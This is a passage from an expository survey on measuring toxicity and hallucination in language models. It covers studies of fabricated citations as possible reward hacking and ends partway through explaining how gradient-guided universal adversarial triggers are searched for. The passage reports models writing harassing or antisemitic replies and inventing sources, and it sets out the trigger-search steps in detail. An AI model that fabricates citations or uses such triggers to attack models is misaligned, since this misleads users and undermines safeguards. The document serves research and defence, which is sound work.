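The classifier's errors also affect some groups more than others. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Gehman and colleagues found that prompts more likely to be in African American English tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.16), and the outputs of GPT-1, GPT-2 and CTRL showed a similar pattern. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the classifier is biased or the texts really differ, but Hartmann and colleagues cite several other studies that found the classifier too quick to flag this dialect. They also report that it misses hate that readers can recognise only with background knowledge, and that it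 gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Comparing models by their toxicity scores can therefore rank a polite model as more toxic than an abusive one.

Some developers used Perspective API to remove toxic pages from their training data and then used it again to test the finished model. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this test can't reveal the filter's mistakes. If Perspective API fails to detect a kind of hate, that hate stays in the training data, and the test fails to detect it in the model's output too.

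Researchers also disagree about what a toxicity score means. Gehman and colleagues treat it as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated the classifier. Hartmann and colleagues reply that Jigsaw did this on a set in which half the texts were toxic. In such a set, 90% of texts scoring 0.9 would be toxic. If only 3% of all texts were toxic, as might be true of a model's output, the figure would be about 22%. Hartmann and colleagues are right about the probabilities, but the scores can still rank texts from less to more toxic.

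The scores also change over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) resubmitted the 2020 prompts to the service in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic had fallen by 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676. The band for the most toxic sentences had shrunk from 25,000 sentences to 5,228. Old outputs from GPT-2 and GPT-3 also scored as less toxic than before. A new model tested in 2023 could therefore have seemed safer than GPT-2 did in its published results, even if it had written exactly the same text.

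Rankings also changed when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for about six months. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd without any change to its outputs. Jigsaw did not number the versions of its classifier or publish a list of changes, according to Hartmann and colleagues, so a researcher reading an older paper usually can't tell which version produced its results.

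Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February 2026 and is not helping users move to another tool. Once the service closes at the end of December, nobody will be able to use it to score new outputs or rescore old ones. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so developers of a new classifier can at least compare their scores with the published ones on those texts.

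Some newer tests use a language model as the judge. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) tests six models in Singapore's low-resource languages (those with little training text) and uses GPT-4o mini to label each reply as hateful or not. Researchers can give such a judge their own definition of hate. But a company can also change or withdraw a commercial judge, so drift remains a problem.

### What safety training changed

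The clearest evidence on safety training comes from *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026), which also used Perspective API to compare small open models before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity figure fell from 20.33% to 2.58% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and from 21.67% to 4.67% for Mistral 7B. On toxic prompts, it fell from 98.75% to 62.79% for Llama and from 99.50% to 79.26% for Mistral.

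It isn't clear exactly what these percentages measure. Zhang and colleagues describe them as average toxicity scores, but an average of 98.75% would exceed the expected maximum of 0.84 that they report for the same model and prompts. The percentages are more likely shares of prompts or outputs. They are useful for comparing models within the study, but not Llama with GPT-2. The comparison also can't separate the effects of safety training from those of the other training that makes a model follow instructions.

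Larger tests gave similar results. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety tests, describes PolygloToxicityPrompts, a set of 425,000 prompts taken from real text in 17 languages. On these prompts, models trained on instructions and human preferences were less toxic than models with only pretraining, and the choice of preference-training method made little difference.

Estimates for ordinary use are rarer, because only the company running a chatbot can see what its users write. For the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, OpenAI took a representative sample of conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final reply to each. An automatic system then labelled the replies that broke OpenAI's policies. OpenAI estimates that about 47 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy and about 20 would break its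 hate policy, compared with 56 and 27 for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

These rates are low, but a service that wrote 100 million replies a day would produce about 47,000 harassing ones. Users would see fewer, because the estimate leaves out the other safeguards OpenAI runs alongside the model. The sample presumably also includes requests for abusive text, so the rate for harmless requests is probably lower. However, OpenAI wrote the policies, built the labelling system and tested its own model. A rude reply may also meet Perspective API's definition of toxic without breaking OpenAI's policies.

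Other published figures are less informative about ordinary use. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives its safety results only as changes from the previous model, such as a difference of 0.10% on an automated test of text replies, so readers can't work out how often either model fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol in every category of a difficult safety test, but warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

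### Where rates remain high

OpenAI builds that difficult test from real conversations that its existing models handled badly. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking broke the harassment policy in 21% of the relevant cases and the hate policy in about 6%. Harassment was the worst of the nine categories, and its rate was about 450 times OpenAI's estimate for ordinary traffic.

Newer models have not always done better on these cases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* shows that GPT-5's compliance with policy on threatening harassment rose from 65.3% in the August 2025 version to 70.6% in the October version. A month later, OpenAI acknowledged "light regressions" on harassment and hateful language in GPT-5.1 Thinking. GPT-5.2 Thinking complied with the harassment policy in 81% of cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 79%, a difference that could be noise.

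These scores also change over time. OpenAI originally reported a harassment score of 74.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, but the GPT-5.4 card lists the same model at 70.6%. The company says it retests the latest version of each older model and that results vary between runs. Comparing models within one card is therefore safer than comparing them across several.

Hostile input can still draw toxic replies, particularly from small open models. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B still had a toxicity figure of 62.79% on toxic prompts. Zhang and colleagues also read a selection of the toxic outputs and judged that all of them depended on the prompt, with insults and profanity often carrying over into the reply. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) tested four small instruction-trained models on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about demographic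 groups, and found that between 33.7% and 39.5% of replies were toxic. The test was meant to be severe, so these are not rates for everyday conversation. But people sometimes give chatbots hostile text, for example when they ask for a summary of an angry thread. Grok's antisemitic replies in 2025 came after it was instructed to match the tone of users' posts.

Failure rates also vary by language. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) tested an instruction-trained Llama model with 8 billion weights on two multilingual sets of prompts. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, its failure rate was 4.75% in English, 5.77% in German and 8.43% in Italian. On RTP-LX, it was 2.31% in English, 3.92% in German, 3.51% in Italian and 1.71% in French. The paper also reports high rates for low-resource languages. Some of the differences between languages may come from the judge used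 to score the text. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective API, for instance, rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

Researchers know much less about long conversations. Gehman and colleagues scored passages of at most 20 tokens, and most later tests also score a single continuation or reply. OpenAI simulates extended conversations in which a difficult user responds to what the model writes, but the results in the GPT-5.4 card cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, not harassment or hate. Single-reply tests can't show whether a model that is polite at first would behave differently after an hour of insults.

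## How often do models hallucinate when nobody attacks them, and why?

Leading models still give wrong answers to difficult factual questions, and how often they do so depends heavily on how readily they abstain. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest overall score but answers about 12% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Argon answers no more than about 4% wrong, partly because it declines many more questions. One cause of wrong answers is pretraining, which leaves a model guessing about facts that rarely or never appear in its training data. Another is that most tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

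### Current rates on difficult questions

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the test has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software engineering. Models answer without web search or other tools. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The company removed questions that had become too easy, so error rates on everyday questions are probably lower.

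Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and abstaining neither adds nor subtracts points.
- The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including partial answers and abstentions.

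At its highest reasoning setting, Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Out of every 100 questions, it therefore answers 79 correctly and about 12 incorrectly, with about 9 partial answers or abstentions. The hallucination rate counts only the 21 questions it didn't answer correctly, so it is 12/21, or about 57%.

The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. If Fable correctly answered 5 of the 9 questions it now leaves unanswered and still made 12 errors, its rate would rise to 12/16, or 75%.

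Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, and its accuracy can be estimated from the net scores to be at most about 65%. The three highest net scores belong to versions of Fable 5.2, and the lowest of these is 64, so Argon's net score is at most 64. If Argon's accuracy is a, its net score is a − 0.04(1 − a), which reaches 64% when a is about 65%. Argon therefore abstains or answers only partially on at least a third of the questions, compared with about 9% for Fable.

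Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a correct one does. If Argon's accuracy is at that ceiling, it gives 65 correct answers and about 1.4 wrong ones per 100 questions, while Fable gives 14 more correct answers and 10.6 more wrong ones. Argon is then the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The net score gives equal weight to the harm and the good.

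A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current test, 8%. On the original version, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in another small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

Models have improved greatly in a year. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announced the original test in November and reported that all but three models were wrong more often than right. The best net score was only slightly above 0. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, but most models score lower on the new one, so easier questions don't explain the rise to 67. Training on published test questions is also unlikely to explain it, because net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

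### Rates when the model has documents

Hallucination is measured differently when a model has source documents to work from. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, another Artificial Analysis test, consists of 120 legal tasks. A panel of three judges grades each piece of work and checks it against the documents supplied with the task. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. The published score is the share of work that passes, so a model can score badly because its legal work is poor, without making anything up.

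Commercial legal research tools search a database of cases before they answer, but they still hallucinate. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33%. The search can return the wrong case, or the model can misdescribe a relevant one. These rates count errors among the tools' answers, so they should not be compared with Fable's 57%.

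### Errors that begin in pretraining

The most developed theory of why models hallucinate comes from Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, three of whom worked at OpenAI. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026; preprint 2025), they argue that a model would make factual errors after pretraining even if its training data contained none.

Their argument compares writing text with a simpler task, judging whether a given text is valid. A model that can't tell valid statements from errors will also have trouble producing only valid ones. To make this precise, they imagine a test called "Is it valid?". Half of its examples are valid texts from the training data, and the other half are errors chosen at random from all plausible ones. The language model counts as judging a text valid if it gives that text a high enough probability.

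The theorem is err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ, where:

- err is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of examples that the model misjudges in the "Is it valid?" test.
- V is the set of valid texts and E is the set of plausible errors, so |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts for each possible error. "I don't know" counts as valid.
- δ measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output and the share of the training data that fall among the texts judged valid. The cut-off for that judgment is a probability of 1/|E|.

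The factor of 2 comes from considering the judge's two possible mistakes separately. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the judge accepts one only if the model gave it a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice that share. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice their share of the test to err.

Now suppose the judge rejects valid texts that make up 30% of the training data, and so 15% of the test. A calibrated model also puts about 30% of its probability on texts below the cut-off. Valid texts can account for little of that 30%, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Almost all of the 30% must therefore go to errors, which is again twice the 15%.

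Pretraining tends to make δ small. If 70% of the training data lay above the cut-off but the model put only 60% of its probability there, raising the probabilities of all those texts together would reduce the training loss, so training would not normally stop at that point.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If the model misjudged 10% of the examples and δ were 1%, it would make errors at least 18% of the time.

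A model is bound to do badly on the test when nothing distinguishes the right answer from the wrong ones, as with the birthday of someone who never appears in the training data. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such gaps are with a method devised by Alan Turing. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people mentioned only once. Then the chance that the next statement from the same source is about someone new is roughly 200/1,000, or 20%. A pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of such birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once is used only to estimate how many others are missing, and the model may get the facts that appear once right.

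The full version of this result includes correction terms and holds with a probability of at least 99%: err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ. Here err is the model's error rate, sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. With an sr of 20%, an m of 364 and perfect calibration, the lower bound on the error rate is about 19% for a billion examples and about 8% for a million. "At least 20%" is therefore an approximation for very large datasets. Kalai and colleagues also show that, in this setting, a calibrated model need not have an error rate much higher than sr.

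The theory fits the fact that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since each capital appears many times in the training data. It also explains why adding "I don't know" to the training data would not be enough. A calibrated model would output that phrase only about as often as it appears in the data.

The birthday argument does not explain invented references well, though they are one of the best-documented kinds of hallucination. Authors and publishers usually mention a book or article in several places, so few references should appear only once in the training data, yet models often make them up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because neural networks store such details less reliably than a database would, which is plausible.

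Other errors come from how a model represents information. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. Models read tokens rather than letters, which makes counting letters harder. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Models can also repeat falsehoods in their training data. The theorem doesn't cover these errors because it assumes the data are correct.

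### Grading that rewards guessing

The theorem applies to models that have only been pretrained. Developers train chatbots further, partly to reduce hallucination, so Kalai and colleagues need another explanation for the errors that remain. They argue that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that rule, a model can never improve its expected score by abstaining, since even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

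Their preprint examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for saying "I don't know". The tenth could give that answer partial credit, but possibly less than it would give a fair answer containing a hallucination. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) made the same criticism of existing benchmarks in *AA-Omniscience* and designed their own to penalise wrong answers.

For the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tested how a simple safeguard affects models' scores under accuracy grading. They gave four models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. With the safeguard, each model answered each question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer counted. Otherwise, the model abstained. The table gives the published accuracy figures and the shares of wrong answers, which are calculated from the published net scores.

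| Model | Correct, no check | Wrong, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

With the check, all four models gave far fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones. Accuracy therefore fell and the net score rose for every model, so whether a developer would adopt the check depends on which measure they use.

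Comparing finished models by accuracy alone can also favor the one that makes more errors. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every SimpleQA question and got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

This is good evidence that accuracy scores favour guessing, but it doesn't show how much hallucination those scores have caused. Showing that would require evidence about how developers choose between models, or an experiment that trained the same model under different scoring rules. The incentive to guess may be weakening. Artificial Analysis now includes both accuracy and the hallucination rate in its overall ranking, though accuracy has twice the weight. Kalai and colleagues would go further by stating the penalty for errors in each benchmark question.

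### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Some researchers argue that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) make this case in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, drawing on earlier work by Xu and colleagues. Their argument relies on the theory of what computers can and cannot compute.

The first proof uses a technique called diagonalisation. It numbers all the models in some class and all possible inputs, then defines the correct answer to each input as anything other than what the model with the same number gives. Every model in the class is therefore wrong about at least one input.

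Mohsin and colleagues also state that every model is wrong about infinitely many inputs, but their printed proof has a slip. It matches input k with model k mod (k + 1), which is always model k, so each model again gets only one guaranteed error. The result is still correct, because matching the inputs with a list that repeats each model infinitely often would prove it.

Their other proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If a language model were wrong about only finitely many programs, someone could combine it with a table of corrections to get a program that was always right. Since that is impossible, the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

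The proofs have limited relevance to ordinary hallucination. The first defines the correct answers in a way that makes the models wrong, so it doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about birthdays or court cases. The second requires the model to answer yes or no. If the model could say "I don't know", it could avoid false statements about the hard cases.

Kalai and colleagues reply in their preprint that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models that have only been pretrained. They describe a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It answers what it can look up or calculate and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. By their theorem, a model that makes no errors must have a large δ, so it can't be calibrated in the way pretraining encourages.

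A model can avoid hallucination by abstaining, but the example given of such a model would be a poor chatbot. The computability argument shows that no model can answer every possible question correctly. In practice, the choice is between leaving more questions unanswered and making more errors, as with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, look for the weakest condition that makes hallucination unavoidable. They use a simplified setting that Kalai and Vempala introduced in 2024, in which a model produces statements without a prompt and its training data contain only facts. A model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements that are not in the training data. A model that hallucinates must be innovating, since everything in the data is true. Das and Srivastava prove that the reverse almost always holds, so they call innovation "an almost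 characterization" of hallucination.

The proof assumes that there are at most K facts, far fewer than the number of possible statements, and that the training data give no reason to think one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. Each of the U unseen statements is then true with probability at most K/U, so a model that innovates hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/U. With a million facts and a billion unseen statements, this lower bound is 99.9%.

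They also prove that, for any d between K/U and 1, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate times (1 − K/(dU)), with probability at least 1 − d. In the same example, if 30% of a model's statements are not in the training data and d is 5%, then with probability at least 95%, at least 29.4% of its statements are false.

Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound became useless once the training data were large enough, so it left open whether more data alone could eliminate hallucination. The new bound on the hallucination rate does not depend on the amount of data. More data could still help by reducing innovation, but a model will continue to hallucinate as long as it produces new statements.

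The second assumption is strong because it rules out reasoning. A model that can add, for example, can justifiably assign a higher probability of being right to one unseen sum than to another. Das and Srivastava discuss a looser version and note that feedback on whether statements are true could reduce hallucination without stopping innovation.

Das and Srivastava also ran a small experiment with very simple models that predict each word from the previous one to six words. They trained these models on 2,350 customer reviews and measured how many of the generated texts were not in the training data. People and four language models judged whether each text could be a review. The more new texts a model produced, the more of its output the judges rejected. However, a text that doesn't read like a review isn't the same as a false statement, and Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the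 pattern holds for modern language models.

### Why models answer unanswerable questions

A model may answer a question even when its internal calculations contain signs that it should abstain. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, using ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights and 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, some come with a passage that does not contain the answer, and some have had one of the necessary documents removed.

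Nguyen and colleagues compared the scores a model gives to possible first tokens of its reply. They took the highest score for a token that begins an answer and subtracted the highest score for a token that begins an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive difference predicts that the model will answer rather than abstain, and predictions made this way matched what the model did 97.6% of the time.

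The difference was also usually higher for questions that had an answer. When one answerable and one unanswerable question were picked at random, it was higher for the answerable one 81% of the time on average. But it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

To find the parts of the network responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable control to each component. They trained the controls to favour answering the answerable questions and abstaining on the others, first while pushing all the controls towards "on" and then towards "off". They kept the components whose controls resisted the push, a median of 5.2% of the total. Components that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers, and those that promote abstention in later ones. They conclude that the signal to abstain often comes too late and is too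 weak to stop the model from answering.

Strengthening the abstention components by up to three times reduced the share of unanswerable test questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable ones they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even strengthening the components a thousandfold did not stop the models from answering some unanswerable questions.

However, removing the components that favour answering made the models answer *more* often, changing 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. The researchers think these components also help the models tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

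The researchers then trained a small network to decide when to abstain, using only signals from the components they had found. It made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own preference. On two benchmarks it had not been trained on, the average gain was smaller, at 6.9 points. The models evidently contained useful information about when to abstain that they did not use.

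This may not explain why models invent birthdays. A question with a missing document often gives some sign that it can't be answered, but a question about an obscure person's birthday looks like one about a famous person's. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions.

### Fake citations after further training

Naboulsi tested whether further training encourages models to invent citations. If the people or programs that rate answers prefer ones with sources but don't check the sources, training could reward fake citations. This would be an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for what its developers want without doing what they want. Naboulsi published the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any models.

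The study used 900 questions about American court cases, medicine and other scientific research. A third asked for well-known works and a third for obscure ones. The remaining third asked for works that do not exist, so any citation in reply was fake. Naboulsi gave the questions to 12 versions of open models, saved at different stages of training, and later added three more.

Base models fabricated citations at a rate of 4.8%, compared with 56.7% for models after further training. Explicitly asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the further-trained models but lowered it in the three original base models. The change was 47.8 percentage points greater in the further-trained models. With three extra model versions included, the difference was still 41.5 points, although the one base model among them fabricated more when asked.

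Longer answers have more room for citations, so Naboulsi also tried a prompt that asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources. The request for citations had the larger effect, by 12.6 points in the planned analysis and 28.4 points after corrections to how replies were processed, so length alone does not explain the result.

One of Naboulsi's main predictions was that, if training rewards fabrication, the increase would be concentrated on the questions that most encourage inventing a source. The study found no such pattern with 12 model versions, which gave it only a 73% chance of detecting the predicted effect, or with 15, which gave it an 83% chance.

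Naboulsi also trained a program to predict which answers people would prefer, based on surface features of the citations and not on whether the sources existed. In 86% of cases, it predicted that people would prefer the further-trained models' answers, mainly because they contained more citations. This shows how a rating system that doesn't check sources could reward fabrication, but not that the developers of these models used one.

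Naboulsi's verdict on the reward-hacking explanation is "possibly, but not proven". Further training also teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that always tries to supply what the user requests will invent a citation when it has no real one. Some of the measured rates may also be too high, because the model that checked citations sometimes failed to find real works. Settling whether reward hacking is the cause would require training otherwise identical models with different rewards, which this study did not do.

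## How is a universal trigger found, and what did the first ones do?

The toxic and false outputs described so far occurred without an attack. Wallace, Feng and colleagues showed in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) that one short sequence of tokens could provoke errors across many inputs. Their program started with filler such as "the the the" and kept swapping in tokens that made the output the researchers wanted more likely. The resulting triggers made a classifier label most positive film reviews negative, a question-answering model give a preset answer to nearly half of some kinds of question, and GPT-2 write racist text in more than half of the samples.

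### One pattern for every image

The idea of a universal attack came from image recognition. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint pattern of pixel changes that would make a classifier change its label for almost any photograph. If k(x) is the label the classifier gives to image x, the pattern v had to meet two conditions:

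- ‖v‖ ≤ ξ, which keeps the pattern faint. In one version, no pixel value could change by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255.
- P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ, which means that adding v changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of images.

Their program went through 10,000 photographs one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed to change a photograph's label, the program computed the smallest extra change that would do so and added it to the pattern. If the pattern then exceeded the strength limit, the program scaled it back to that limit. On 50,000 photographs not used in the search, the finished patterns changed between 78% and 94% of the labels, depending on the network. For one network, a pattern built from only 500 photographs still changed more than 30% of the labels, even though the classifier had 1,000 categories.

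### Why text needs a different method

This method relies on small adjustments. A program can change a pixel value from 120 to 121, but it can't make the word "film" 1% more like another word.

A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker with white-box access can calculate which way to move an embedding to make the wanted output more likely. Ordinary gradient descent would take a small step in that direction, but the new point would almost never be the embedding of a real token, so nobody could type it.

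Trying every possible sequence is not practical either. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 1.6 × 10^28 sequences of six.

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) found a way to use gradients without taking small steps. They attacked a classifier that read news articles character by character and sorted them into world news, sport, business, and science and technology. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about the South African township of Soweto changed the classifier's label from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%.

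HotFlip represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks which character it is. Replacing character a with character b therefore subtracts 1 in a's place and adds 1 in b's. The model's loss, J, measures how badly it predicts the correct label, and HotFlip estimates that the swap changes J by ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a. One run of the model and one gradient calculation give this estimate for every possible swap in the text. Measuring the effects directly would take a separate run for each swap, or about 14,000 runs for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70.

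To combine several changes, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps a few of the best partial solutions at each step. This made the classifier choose a wrong label with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the articles tested. When 50% confidence was enough, the attack changed an average of about 4% of the characters. People could still read the altered articles and sorted them with a median accuracy of 85.7%, compared with 87.5% for the originals.

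HotFlip was much less successful at replacing whole words. Replacing "good" with "bad" changes what a film review means, so a classifier that changes its label has made no mistake. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements with a similar meaning, and found adversarial versions of just 41 reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. A universal trigger avoids this restriction because it adds words to the original text instead of replacing any. The added words are easy to see, though, and they must not change the correct answer.

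### The objective and the search

Wallace and colleagues wanted the trigger that solves

argmin over t_adv of E_{t∼T} [ L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) ]

where:

- t_adv is the trigger.
- t is an input, such as a film review, drawn from a collection T.
- f(t_adv; t) is the model's output when the trigger comes before the input.
- ỹ is the output the attacker wants, such as "negative".
- L is the loss, which is low when the model gives ỹ a high probability.
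- E is the average over inputs.

Averaging the loss over reviews makes the trigger universal, because a sequence that works on only one review hardly lowers the average. For a classifier, L is −log p(ỹ), where ỹ is the wanted label. The loss is about 3.0 when the model gives that label a probability of 5%, and about 0.1 when the probability is 90%.

The search has five steps:

1. Choose a length and fill the trigger with a neutral token.
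2. Attach the trigger to a batch of inputs, run the model, and compute the gradient ∇L of the average loss for each trigger token's embedding.
3. For each position in the trigger, estimate how much every token in the vocabulary would change the loss, and shortlist the most promising.
4. Work through the trigger from left to right, trying the shortlisted tokens in the model itself, and keep the sequence or sequences with the lowest measured loss.
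5. Repeat with new batches until the trigger settles.

The estimate in step 3 comes from HotFlip. If the current token has embedding e and a possible replacement has embedding e′, the estimated change in loss is (e′ − e)·∇L. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. The formula is the first-order term of a Taylor approximation, which treats the loss as a straight slope starting at e. The method swaps one real token for another, so the trigger is always text that someone could type. For the models tested, scoring the whole vocabulary this way took less computation than running the model once.

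Step 4 is a beam search. For film reviews, the program shortlisted 20 words for each position and kept only the best sequence, so a full pass over a three-word trigger took 60 measurements. For reading comprehension, it kept five sequences at a time. This helped considerably, because a word that looks second best on its own may combine better with the next one. Keeping more sequences made little or no difference for the classifiers.

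### A worked example

Suppose a sentiment classifier uses two-number embeddings, and the trigger is a single word with embedding (x, y). The classifier computes a score z = x + 2y − y² − r, where r measures how positive the review is. It gives "negative" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The attacker has two positive reviews, with r = 1 and r = 3. The trigger starts as "the", at (0, 0). The classifier gives "negative" a probability of 27% for the first review and 5% for the second. The losses are 1.31 and 3.05, which average 2.18.

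At this point, the average gradient is (−0.84, −1.68), so increasing either number should lower the loss. There are three candidate words:

| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Measured change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ticket | (0, 2) | −3.4 | 0.0 |
| harbour | (1, 1) | −2.5 | −1.4 |
| window | (−1, 0) | +0.8 | +0.9 |

For "harbour", the estimate is 1 × (−0.84) + 1 × (−1.68), or about −2.5. "Ticket" has the best estimate but is useless. The straight-line estimate assumes that the score keeps rising with y as fast as it does at the start, but 2y − y² peaks at y = 1 and returns to zero at y = 2. The predicted fall of 3.4 in the loss was also impossible, because the loss started at 2.18 and can't go below zero.

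If the program shortlists two words and runs the model only on those, it discards "window" and picks "harbour". The probability of "negative" rises to 73% for the first review and 27% for the second, so the model labels only the first one negative. A longer trigger might change both labels.

### How reliable the estimate is

In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) used a similar search to find individual prompts that led a larger version of GPT-2 to specified outputs. They point out the same weakness, which is that first-order estimates get worse with distance from the current token. Their program averages gradients taken at several random tokens instead of using only the current one, which worked better in their tests.

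*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) measured the problem on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, while searching for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside the model. Among replacements drawn from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates, those ranked near the top were not much more likely to help than those near the bottom. When top-ranked replacements did help, however, the gains were often much larger. The program measures each candidate because the estimate is good enough to produce a shortlist but not to pick the best one.

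The estimate has an advantage over taking a small step and choosing the nearest real word. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a reimplementation based on Wallace's code, three words found by the small-step method cut accuracy on positive film reviews from 91.0% to 68.0%, while the original search cut it to 8.6%. Wallace and colleagues had also tried small steps and found them slower.

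More surprisingly, random search also did well. Arockiaraj and colleagues drew words at random, kept those with the lowest loss, and reduced accuracy to 11.3%. But their search was allowed to use openly negative words, and gradients matter less when many words would work. Its best trigger was "pointless sooooo lifeless". Random search did worse with triggers meant to turn negative reviews positive, leaving accuracy at 20.3%, compared with 9.3% for the gradient search.

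### Film reviews

Wallace and colleagues attacked a small neural network that classified film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with 86.4% accuracy. They banned a list of sentiment words from the search for triggers. A person might also be unsure how to label a review that begins by calling the film lifeless, so such a trigger would show little about the classifier's weaknesses. As in their other experiments, they built the triggers on one set of examples and tested them on another.

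The search for a three-word trigger returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these words to the start of positive reviews made the classifier label more of them negative, reducing its accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger reduced accuracy to 46%, and a ten-word trigger reduced it to 13%.

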